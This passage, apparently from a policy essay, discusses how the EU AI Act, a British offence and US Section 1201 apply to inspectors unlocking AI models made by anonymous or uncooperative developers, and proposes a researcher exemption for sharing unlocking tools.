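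The AI Act is the most useful of these for dealing with a company that is cooperative or only reluctant. The Commission can ask for the unlocked original, so the strength of the lock does not matter. The Act is nearly useless against someone who fine-tunes a model at home and uploads it under a false name. The British offence does cover the people who download and share that model, some of whom may be easier to trace than its maker.

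Inspectors cannot force an anonymous maker to unlock a model, so they need the freedom to break the locks on such models and share their methods. Section 1201 should not prevent this. A maker of illegal models is unlikely to go to court, but an inspector's unlocking tool might also work on an honest company's models, and that company could sue. The exemptions that the Copyright Office grants every three years cannot solve this, because they do not cover tools. Congress could add a permanent exception that lets qualified researchers share unlocking tools with one another, while keeping the ban on selling them to the public.
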